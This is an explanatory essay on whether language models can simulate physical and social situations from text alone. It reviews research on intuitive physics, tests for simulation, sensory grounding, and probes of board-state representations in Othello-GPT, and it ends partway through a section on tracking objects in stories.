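# Whether an AI can simulate physical and social situations from description alone

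## What it means to simulate a situation internally

In mental simulation, a person or machine predicts the outcome of a situation by advancing an internal model of it step by step. Psychologists have studied this ability in people for half a century. Artificial intelligence researchers now debate whether a language model, a neural network that learns by predicting text, can do something similar for objects and people described to it only in writing.

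A standard example is the water-pouring problem. Two glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, hold water up to the same level. If both are tipped slowly at the same rate, the wide one spills first. Most people who reason about this in the abstract get it wrong. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which 19 of 20 people who did not picture the glasses gave a wrong answer. But people are almost always right when they close their eyes and turn an empty or imaginary glass until the water would start to pour, according to Hegarty's review, *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (2004). The review also found that these answers were not systematically related to the ones people give from explicit knowledge.

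Two variations suggest that people do more than form a mental picture. People told to imagine molasses tilted the glass further, and said they were allowing for how slowly it flows. People who lay down and held the glass sideways could no longer do the task, apparently because they could not ignore the real direction of gravity. But everyone in these experiments had poured thousands of drinks, and it is an open question how much of that experience an AI can replace by only reading about pouring.

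### From Craik to the physics engine

The classic account of internal simulation comes from the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thought provides a "small-scale model" of outside events. For example, an engineer can design a bridge in the mind and know that it will bear a train, without building trial bridges to see which collapse. Craik split the process into three steps: translating outside events into symbols, deriving new symbols by reasoning, and translating those back into events.

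A model does not have to look like the thing it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations as tides do and so gives the right water level. As the example suggests, Craik did not think that only minds could predict in this way. He also recognized that a model is bound to break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates.

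Seventy years later, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, made the idea testable with numbers. They proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", like the software that makes objects fall and collide in video games. On this account, a person looking at a stack of blocks builds a rough three-dimensional model of it, with some uncertainty about where each block sits and whether a small push might disturb it. The person then runs the model forward a few times, varying the starting positions and pushes slightly, and judges from the results what the stack will do.

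Thirteen people judged how likely each of 60 towers of ten blocks was to fall. Their average judgments correlated at 0.92 with the noisy simulation, but at only 0.64 with a simulation that used the blocks' exact positions and no extra pushes. One tower was delicately balanced but would have stood. People rated it among the least stable, and the noisy simulation predicted that it would almost certainly fall. This shared mistake is better evidence for the noisy simulation than a shared success would be, because many different methods can produce a correct answer. Battaglia and colleagues estimated that people based each judgment on only three to seven simulation runs.

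A mental engine could be crude and still work. Ullman, Spelke and colleagues point out in *Mind Games* (2017) that game engines constantly take shortcuts, since the results only have to look right for a second or two. They wrap complicated shapes in simple boxes to detect collisions, and they stop computing objects at rest until something hits them.

### The simulation loop

All these proposals share a procedure, which Davis and Marcus write out as a short program in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning* (2016). The program begins with a state, the facts about the situation at one moment that are needed to predict what happens next. A transition rule turns that state into the state a moment later. The program then applies the rule to each new state until it meets a stopping condition. The resulting chain of predicted states is called a rollout.

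Their example is a falling ball. The state is the ball's height x and its upward velocity v. With a time step Δ and gravitational acceleration g, the transition rule is:

next height = x + vΔ

next velocity = v − gΔ

The loop stops when x reaches zero or less. Suppose the ball drops from one metre, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and each step lasts a tenth of a second. After five steps the ball is 2 centimetres above the floor, and the sixth step puts it below the floor, so the predicted time of impact is 0.6 seconds. The true time is 0.45 seconds. The prediction is too late because each update moves the ball at the speed it had when the step began, even though the ball speeds up during the step. Steps of a hundredth of a second give 0.46 seconds but require 46 updates instead of six.

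The same loop can apply to social situations. For a quarrel between neighbours, the state would include what each of them believes and wants, and the transition rule would have to supply what each says or does next. The rule can be probabilistic. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as a probability distribution over next states, given the current state, the action taken and the environment. A learned predictor of this kind is often called a world model. Zhu notes that the term is ambiguous and that people also apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict actions. For simulation, the relevant sense is the narrow one, a learned predictor of how an environment changes, often given an action. This predictor may be a separate network or part of a larger one.

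Ullman (2026), in *Intuitive Physics*, counts a computation as a simulation only if it works in steps and the intermediate steps correspond to states the world would pass through. For example, a computer can rotate a shape by swapping the rows and columns of a table of coordinates, one swap at a time. The first and last tables describe real positions of the shape, but the ones in between do not describe a partly rotated shape, so the procedure calculates the rotation without simulating it.

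### Three routes to a correct prediction

Hegarty's review describes three ways people work out what will happen in a physical situation. They may simulate it by imagining the thing moving, or they may use one of two methods that take less effort. The first is to recall a similar case. Someone asked what happens when you step into a brim-full bath may remember a swimmer diving into a very full pool and transfer the result. The second is to apply a rule. Someone asked which way a gear turns may use the rule that interlocking gears turn in opposite directions.

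The water-pouring problem can be approached in all three ways. A person might recall how easily a wide, shallow bowl spills. *Learning Through Simulation* (Aronowitz and Lombrozo, 2020) gives a geometric argument that involves no imagined pouring. A half-full glass spills when the water surface runs from the rim down to the opposite bottom corner, because that diagonal cuts the glass into equal halves. A glass as wide as it is tall spills at 45 degrees, and a narrower glass has a steeper diagonal and must tip further. More generally, a glass of height h and width d, at least half full up to level l, spills at the angle whose tangent is 2(h − l)/d. Anyone who knows this formula can immediately tell which of two such glasses must tip further.

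Much of the dispute about language models is about these routes. Melanie Mitchell describes two camps in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is a "projection of the world" and that a network trained on it learns a usable representation of that world. Critics such as the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati attribute the models' success to "approximate retrieval" from an enormous store of training text, which is the recall route on a large scale.

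It is also unsettled how often people simulate. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus have argued for a decade that people do it much less than the physics-engine account implies, partly because a rule is often enough. If you put some objects in a box, close the lid and shake it hard, you know they are still inside because objects in a closed container stay there. Simulating every collision would take a huge amount of computation. Sometimes people lack the information to simulate at all. If an airline loses a locked suitcase and it turns up battered in another city three days later, you can be sure the shirt you packed is still inside without knowing what happened to the suitcase on the way.

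Human error is a harder objection to answer. People do badly when asked to draw the path of a pendulum bob after its string is cut, but do well when asked to place a bucket to catch it. If they used the same physically correct simulation for both tasks, they should do well at both. Davis and colleagues also found that people sometimes rate a combination of two physical events as more likely than one of the events alone. People who judged likelihood by counting outcomes across simulated runs could not make that mistake, because every run that contains both events also contains each of them. Davis and colleagues conclude that simulation is at most a small part of a larger system.

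Defenders of the physics engine have answered some of these objections. Ullman and colleagues note that many of the famous errors disappear when people see realistic moving scenes instead of sketches, though they accept that people solve some problems by other means and are poor at simulating spinning objects. Battaglia and colleagues tried to predict the tower judgments from visible features such as height, without any physics, and the fit was consistently worse than with simulation. Ullman's survey of the field reports no strong consensus, and several current theories combine simulation with rules of thumb. This mixed view looks right on the evidence, since the tower results are hard to explain without something like simulation, which alone does not easily explain the pendulum drawings. There is no reason to expect a machine to rely on a single method when people don't, so whether it simulates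 should be asked separately for each task.

### Four tests for simulation

A correct answer doesn't show whether a system simulated the situation or used another method. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, give the example of a pendulum whose string is cut, where a physics engine and a formula predict that the bob will end up in the same place. Telling the methods apart requires other evidence, and four tests are useful for machines as well as for people.

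One way to test whether a system simulates a situation internally is to look for the situation's state inside the system and try to change it. In a neural network, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given fact from the network's internal activity. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) set conditions that keep this test from being trivial. The probe must be simple, and an equally simple probe on the raw input must fail, because otherwise the network has added nothing. Changing the internal representation must also change the output to match, which shows that the network uses what the probe finds. They cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. When researchers fixed the neuron at one value, the network wrote praise, and at another it wrote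 complaints. A lookup table that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe would not count as having a model of the game, however accurate it was. The test shows that a network represents a situation, but not that it computes how the situation develops, a gap Li and colleagues leave open on purpose.

The second test alters the scene in a way that is new to the system and checks whether the answer changes correctly. Battaglia and colleagues built pairs of towers that had identical geometry but differed in which blocks were heavy, with colour marking the blocks that weighed ten times as much as the others. People's judgments shifted much as the simulation's did. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.80 with the simulation, but only 0.63 with a version that ignored weight. Passing this test is strong evidence that a system is not just recalling answers, provided the alteration really is new, but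 weaker evidence that it is not applying rules. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) notes that rule-based reasoning could be about as flexible as simulation if the core rules covered general physical behaviour.

Third, difficulty should grow with the number of steps. In the gear experiments that Hegarty reviews, people judged whether a knob on one gear would meet a groove on another, and their response time rose in proportion to the angle the gears had to turn. It did not rise this way when they had learned an analytic shortcut. In a system of pulleys, people took longer to work out how a pulley moved if it was further along the chain from the rope. For a language model, the natural counterpart of response time is the amount of reasoning it writes out before answering. If the model has to answer immediately, researchers can measure its error rate instead.

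The last test is whether errors accumulate along the rollout. Davis and Marcus describe a program that simulates a pendulum with the simplest updating method. The pendulum swings a little higher each time and eventually goes over the top. Each update is nearly correct, but it starts from the slightly wrong state that the previous update produced. Growing error alone doesn't establish a rollout, because a formula with a slightly wrong starting speed also drifts further off over time. A more specific sign is that if a state halfway along is wrong, the later states are wrong in just the way that follows from it. A very accurate transition rule would make these errors hard to see, so the absence of visible drift is only weak evidence against a rollout.

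### Four strengths of the claim

The claim that an AI can simulate the world from description can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest version of the claim is that an AI can predict what happens in familiar situations, such as that a glass pushed off a table will fall and probably break. Text describes such events so often that the AI could answer from recall, so a correct prediction is almost no evidence of simulation.

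Battaglia and colleagues point out that anyone can see, without having tried either, that a cast-iron skillet would upset a precarious stack of dishes far more than a paper plate would. To predict such new situations consistently, a system needs a transition rule, or a good set of general rules, that holds outside the examples it learned from.

Acquiring a skill without practice requires more than prediction. Zhu distinguishes a world model from a policy, which selects an action based on what has happened so far, and a skill is a policy. *Mental Simulation as Substitute for Experience* (Kappes and Morewedge, 2016) includes mental practice among the cases where imagining an activity brings people the benefits of doing it. But the people who benefit already have bodies and some experience of using them. Aronowitz and Lombrozo add that a real swing and an imagined swing teach different things.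 The imagined one brings out what your current model predicts, while the real one is the most direct way to find out where that model is wrong. Anyone who makes the strongest claim, that enough thought makes practice unnecessary, has to explain how the model's errors would be corrected.

The strongest version of the claim is that a system could discover laws that no text states. Kepler's laws let astronomers predict where the planets would appear, but MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) notes that Newton took decades more to find the underlying principles, which also cover cannonballs and tides. Simulation can produce knowledge that is new to whoever runs it. People in the gear experiments began by imagining each gear turn, noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, and then used that as a rule. But the regularity was already implicit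 in what they knew about gears. A rollout works out the consequences of its transition rule, and if the rule is wrong or omits a force, running the rollout for longer will not by itself reveal the error.

### What a language model is

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that token more likely, repeating this across an enormous body of writing. Nobody programs in a theory of liquids, but, as Zhu notes, the text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so predicting the next words sometimes means predicting what happened next. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens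 the behavior that earned a reward.

Developers train the leading models of late 2026 on images as well as text, and by trial and error on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where software can often check the result. World models trained on video depart further from text. A system that has learned about the world from text alone is therefore partly an idealisation. When a current model gets the water-pouring problem right, photographs of tilted glasses may have helped along with written descriptions. Trial and error on code and mathematics gives a model direct experience of programs and proofs, but not of physical objects such as glasses and water.

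## What text says about the world and what it leaves out

A system trained only on text can simulate a situation using only the facts that its training text states or implies. Writers rarely state that violet looks more like purple than like olive, or that two towns are 50 kilometres apart. But such facts influence which words people use together, so a language model can recover many of them. Text contains much weaker evidence about how things feel and how people move their bodies.

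### Placing towns on a map by counting words

The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." People who mention a town often mention nearby towns too, because the towns share roads, newspapers and governments.

Suppose three towns, A, B and C, lie on a straight coast road, and you have thousands of newspapers but no map. You count how often each pair of names appears in the same passage, and divide by the number you would expect if writers picked the names independently. Suppose the ratio is 1.88 for A and B, the same for B and C, and 1.45 for A and C. A and C have the lowest ratio, so they are probably the farthest apart, with B between them.

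Getting distances takes a rule that connects counts to kilometres. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, convert each ratio r into a score that is close to its logarithm:

score = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1)

The neighbouring towns score 0.61, and A and C score 0.37. Karkada and colleagues found that for months and for historical years, such scores fall roughly exponentially with the distance d between the two items, following score = e^(−d/σ), where σ sets how fast they fall. If the towns follow the same rule with a σ of 100 kilometres, scores of 0.61 and 0.37 correspond to distances of about 50 and 100 kilometres. B is therefore halfway between A and C, although no newspaper contained this fact. The counts don't determine the map's scale or which way is north, but you can settle both by looking up the true positions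 of a few towns.

A language model turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Karkada and colleagues proved that in simple models that learn only from counts of word pairs, this is enough to arrange the vectors in orderly shapes, such as a circle for the twelve months and a curved line for the years of history. The same shapes appear in large language models. The circle of months largely survived even when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, also vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the reasoning to other kinds of symmetry, including one in the chords of Bach's chorales.

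Text can contain clues to a real place's location without stating its coordinates. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) looked for words whose vectors resemble those of place names further east, west, north or south. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Names of western places were closer to American universities such as Purdue, and names of southern places were closer to words such as "dengue". Similarity to some of these words correlated with latitude or longitude, with correlations of up to 0.45.

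### How good the map is

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) found in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* that early language models contained only limited geographic information, though the larger models contained more.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a world map from Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They fed in the names of 39,585 places and trained a probe to read each place's latitude and longitude from the model. On places the probe had not seen in training, the largest model reached an R² of 0.91. R² is the share of variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 would be perfect. The score was 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City, many of which are obscure.

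A probe can score well even if the network contains no map. If the network encodes only which country a place is in, the probe can learn where each country is and put every place at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of the probe's training. Its errors more than doubled but were still much smaller than chance would produce. It tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position, which they call weak evidence for a real map.

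Barenholtz's results suggest that the simpler explanation is more likely. He repeated the test with fixed word vectors computed from word counts, with no network to process the name in context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² between 0.50 and 0.59. When each place had its own vector, learned from the words around links to its Wikipedia article, the score rose to 0.79, against about 0.89 for the smallest Llama-2 model on the same places. Guessing the average position of each place's country gives 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2 ordered places poorly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out entire continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the places left out.

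Llama-2 was still much more precise than the Wikipedia vectors, with a median error of 758 kilometres instead of 2,448. But simulating a journey requires the distance between towns in the same country, and a 758-kilometre error is too large for that. The Llama-2 models tested are small and date from 2023, and a current model may do much better. Barenholtz's result is encouraging on the narrower question of what text contains, since even crude word statistics hold much of the information in a world map. Text also contains information about dates. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, put presidential speeches in rough chronological order using only the vectors that commercial models return for each text.

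Gurnee and Tegmark themselves say such representations are not a "dynamic causal world model". A map describes part of a situation's state but doesn't include a rule for how that state changes.

### Colour, pitch and taste

Almost nobody writes down how similar two colours look, unlike the distances between towns, which appear in atlases. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models could learn this from text anyway. Using the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples, they placed the 18 most common colour words in a standard colour space, where distance matches how different two colours look. They then compared how similar the words were in this space with how similar the same words' vectors were in three language models.

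The match was real but modest. The rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, peaked at about 0.25 for BERT, a Google model from 2018, and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. The colours BERT placed closest to "violet" included purple, lavender and pink, while aqua, olive and black were among the furthest away, as they are for the human eye. Simple vectors learned from word counts reached 0.23, so much of this order can be recovered from which words appear near colour words.

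Later models did far better when researchers asked them for judgments directly. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities*, had GPT models rate how similar pairs of stimuli would seem to a person. The stimuli were colours, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and musical timbres, all given as text. The models' ratings correlated significantly with people's for all six. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral that psychologists use to describe pitch, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4, which had also trained on images, was not consistently better on the visual tasks.

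A model could produce these ratings without anything like seeing or hearing. Books on colour theory and music explicitly describe the colour wheel and the octave, and a model can compare two frequencies by arithmetic. Marjieh and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language carries, which seems right. The results do not show whether a model could use that information to predict something new, such as how a coat will look under a street lamp.

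### What people born blind know about appearance

People born blind are a useful comparison because they learn about colour largely from what others say. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could memorise facts about colour but would not understand it. Marina Bedny's research group at Johns Hopkins University has found nearly the reverse.

In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed on everything except colour. If blind people learned by remembering descriptions, we would expect more agreement on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they instead worked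 out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, they gave a bat the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

Inference also explains what blind people know about colour itself. In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to share a colour more often than two cars. They also made similar predictions about invented objects and gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign's colour serves a purpose while a car's depends on the buyer's taste. In other work, Bedny's group found that blind people distinguish verbs such as "flash", "glow" and "blaze" by much the same features as sighted people do, including how bright the light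 is and whether it is steady.

So people can learn a general theory of something they have never perceived and use it to predict new cases. The comparison with a language model is limited, though, because people born blind handle fruit, stroke animals and move through the same space as everyone else, and a text-only model does none of this. A model also learns from far more text than a person does, so it has little trouble with facts the blind participants missed, such as that bananas are yellow.

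### Where text falls short

The clearest evidence of a gap comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which compared people's ratings of about 4,400 English words with those of four models. Seven of the rating scales were fairly abstract, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including smell, touch and sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a body part, such as the hand or foot. The researchers had to ask the models how "human beings" experience each word because the models kept replying that they had no body.

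The models did best on the abstract scales. In 16 of 28 comparisons there, the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. Those six results all came from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, and none came from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM, which were trained only on text.

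Image training seemed to help most where vision matters. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each scale followed the visual one in people's ratings. The more closely a scale did so, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5, and this relationship accounted for 70 percent of the variation in improvement between scales. It accounted for 26 percent when they compared Google's Gemini with PaLM. Ratings of touch also improved even though neither model had touched anything, presumably because people can often see how a thing would feel. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in ways the companies have not disclosed, so image training may not explain all of the improvement.

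Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on movement. Writers may describe movement less often, or knowledge of it may depend more on having a body. If the problem is a lack of descriptions, more or better data could fix it. Some evidence suggests that the models contain more information than their answers show. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work in which further training on a sample of human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings of other words.

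The models in the main experiment date from 2023, but newer models also show a gap. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked each model to list whatever came to mind for abstract words. A person given the word "art" might think of a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The models listed more associated words than people do, and fewer feelings. No model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern above 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Bigger models did not match the human pattern any better than smaller ones.

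When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked for ratings of how strongly a word relates to colour, emotion, movement and so on, the best model reached 0.76, not far below the human ceiling of 0.87, and larger models did score higher. The models can supply much of this knowledge when asked directly, but they don't retrieve it unprompted as people do. This matters for simulation, where nobody tells the system in advance that the wetness of a handle will be important.

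*Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) compared AI models with people in Florida, Poland and London on questionnaires about how vividly they could imagine things such as a rising sun, the touch of fur or the smell of burning wood. The researchers drew a network for each group, linking two items if people who found one vivid also tended to find the other vivid, after controlling for the other items. They then compared how strongly each item was connected in the different networks. On a questionnaire about visual scenes, the median correlation was 0.66 between human groups but 0.13 between models and people. On one that covered all the senses, the figures were 0.76 and 0.09. Human ratings on the second questionnaire also formed clusters that matched the senses almost perfectly, while most of the models'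 ratings formed a single cluster.

Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that the human networks reflect memories built up through experience, which text does not reproduce. The study's design could also explain the difference. Each artificial "population" was 600 runs of a single model playing different characters, many of them instructed to have weak, typical or extremely vivid imagery. Such an instruction pushes all the ratings up or down together, which could by itself make the clusters less distinct. The study also covered only six open models, none of them among the strongest. It is much weaker evidence of a gap than the word ratings are.

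### The octopus and the pure thinker

Some philosophers and linguists think that no amount of data of this kind could close the gap. The best-known argument is a thought experiment in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place.

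In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus that has learned English only by intercepting two islanders' messages impersonates one of them to the other. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it worked out. Later, a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help because it has no idea what "coconut", "bear" or "stick" refer to. They define meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system can't learn this link from expressions alone.

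The bear example has turned out to be a poor prediction of behaviour. Today's language models readily give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they have learned from millions of people who wrote about bears, sticks and emergencies, not just from two islanders' conversations. This doesn't refute the argument about meaning, but only because of how Bender and Koller define meaning. The catapult example is more interesting here because the octopus would have to foresee which part bends or slips to say how a new design would perform. Experiments can test whether it can do so, however we define understanding.

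*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that a lack of sensory grounding does not automatically disqualify language models as models of the mind, because informed people still disagree about how much human concepts depend on the senses. Language models should instead be judged on whether they explain human behaviour worse than grounded models do, especially for concepts where the senses ought to matter.

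In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that thinking does not require senses, because there could be a "pure thinker" that has none and still thinks about mathematics, logic or its own existence. He accepts that such a being would have a limited range of thoughts. It presumably could not think about the way red looks as a sighted person does. He concludes that language models' lack of senses does not prove that they don't think, but he does not claim that they do.

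How much it matters that text leaves things out depends on the task. In the water-pouring problem, you can use geometry to predict which of two glasses spills first from their shapes, without knowing what water feels like. But to work out how hard to grip a wet glass, you need specific facts about skin, water and glass. It makes little difference whether you get those facts by touch or from a table of measurements.

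### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, provided perhaps the most striking evidence of what a person can learn through talk. He had spent more than thirty years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space produced by violent cosmic events, but had never done the physics himself. In 2006 he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other specialists read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell who the physicist was, and the other two picked Collins.

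Collins calls this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. He contrasts it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. In similar tests on perception, he and his colleagues found that colour-blind people, who have spent their lives hearing others talk about colour, could pass as having normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch failed to pass as having it, since few of them have spent much time talking about it.

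The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long argued that intelligence depends on having a body and coping with the world through it. Collins made the weaker claim that a community's language reflects the bodies of the people who speak it, but an individual can learn that language with hardly any use of their own body. His example was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind and severely disabled but had learned a great deal from books that others read to her.

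Evan Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins debated this in *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2007). Selinger replied that Madeleine's body could still help her make sense of what she heard, since she had a front and a back, could feel pain and touch, and had a sense of her body in space. Dreyfus doubted that talk alone gives a full command of a practice's language, because experts respond to details they have learned to notice by acting in it. The reply to the Madeleine example seems strong to me as a point about evidence, because no human being can test whether learning is possible with no body at all. Collins also had a body, and he had watched the physicists at work.

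A language model is closer to that test case, but it also lacks the long conversation with practitioners, who correct a learner's mistakes, that Collins considers essential to interactional expertise. He holds that reading a field's journals gives much thinner knowledge. Even if language models do acquire full interactional expertise, it would support only part of the claim about simulation. Collins could judge whether an experiment made sense, but his expertise would not have qualified him to align the lasers.

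### What writing rarely records

Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that language makes reasoning manageable because it keeps the facts people care about and drops the rest. He points out that half a minute of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. However, physical outcomes often depend on the details that language leaves out.

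Text often leaves out how much force an everyday task takes. A recipe may tell you to knead dough until it is elastic, and a repair manual may tell you to tighten a screw until it is snug, but neither tells you how hard to press. Engineers publish tables of friction and bolt torque, but they have little reason to publish one for a child holding a wet glass.

Timing is nearly as rare in text. A novelist may write that a waiter caught a glass as it fell from a table, but not that he had about 0.4 seconds to do it. A model can calculate that time from the height of the table, but it would have much more trouble working out when his fingers had to start closing.

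There are few words for textures. "Rough" describes bark, sandpaper and a cat's tongue, which are easy to tell apart by touch. Writers usually resort to comparisons that assume the reader has touched the object used for comparison.

People leave some facts and quantities out of text because everyone knows them. A story that mentions a cup of coffee, for example, hardly ever gives the cup's weight or says that it is open at the top. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) found that a huge collection of text mentioned people who "murdered" far more often than people who "breathed". Such counts are therefore a poor guide to how often events happen in daily life.

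The hardest things to recover from text are skills that people cannot put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and said that we know more than we can tell. Cyclists keep their balance by steering slightly into each fall, but most cannot tell you that they do, and reading about it will not keep a beginner upright. Tom Reed's distinction between writing about a task and a record of doing it applies here, because a record could include steering movements that the rider never noticed.

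Scientists' written descriptions of their equipment can leave out details needed to build it. In the early 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, and found none that had succeeded using published papers alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Even those people could not have written complete instructions, because some successful builders had kept certain electrical leads short without knowing that the length mattered.

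## How a language model holds a described scene and moves it forward

To simulate a described scene, a language model has to store the scene's current state and update it as events happen. The stored state is hard to find because a model's internal activity consists of unlabelled numbers, often thousands for each token. Some of the clearest evidence comes from board games, where a short program can compute the true state after every move and researchers can compare it with what the network has stored.

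### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change discs far from the new one, and you can't tell a disc's current colour just from who placed it.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Its vocabulary had one word for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and its only task was to predict the next word. Its training data included no description of the board, of which squares were neighbours or of discs changing colour.

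After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model made an illegal move its first choice only 0.01 percent of the time. It could not have done this by memorising games, because another copy, trained without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening move, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes got about 1.7 percent of squares wrong. Probes of the same kind got about 26 percent wrong in an untrained copy of the network, so most of this information came from what the network had learned.

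Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this board by changing it. They adjusted the activity until the probe read the disc on one square as black instead of white, for example. Then they let the network finish its computation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activity alone. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach. The network cannot have seen these positions in training, so this is strong evidence that it works out moves from the board and does not just recall them.

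The probes that worked were themselves small neural networks. Linear probes, the simplest kind, only take a weighted sum of the activity, and they were wrong about more than 20 percent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so its code for a black disc switches with every move. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right about 99.6 percent of them at the best layer. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc in the model's internal board by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer, which changed the predicted moves as accurately as the earlier method had. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World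 Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board's layout from all of them.

Othello-GPT doesn't always depend on the full board, though. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, especially towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But changing the network's internal representation of the board late in the game still changed its moves. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts, much as people combine simulation with rules of thumb.

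### Following objects through a story

Ordinary language models have to infer the state of a scene from sentences. A common test lists what is in several boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The model should continue with "apple".

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes how LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, answers a question about which object is in a box. Some of the model's attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, pass along the position of the box in question. A group of 40 other heads use that position to find the object in the matching sentence and copy it into the answer. The model can therefore go back to the text when the question comes, so it doesn't need to build a picture of the boxes in advance.

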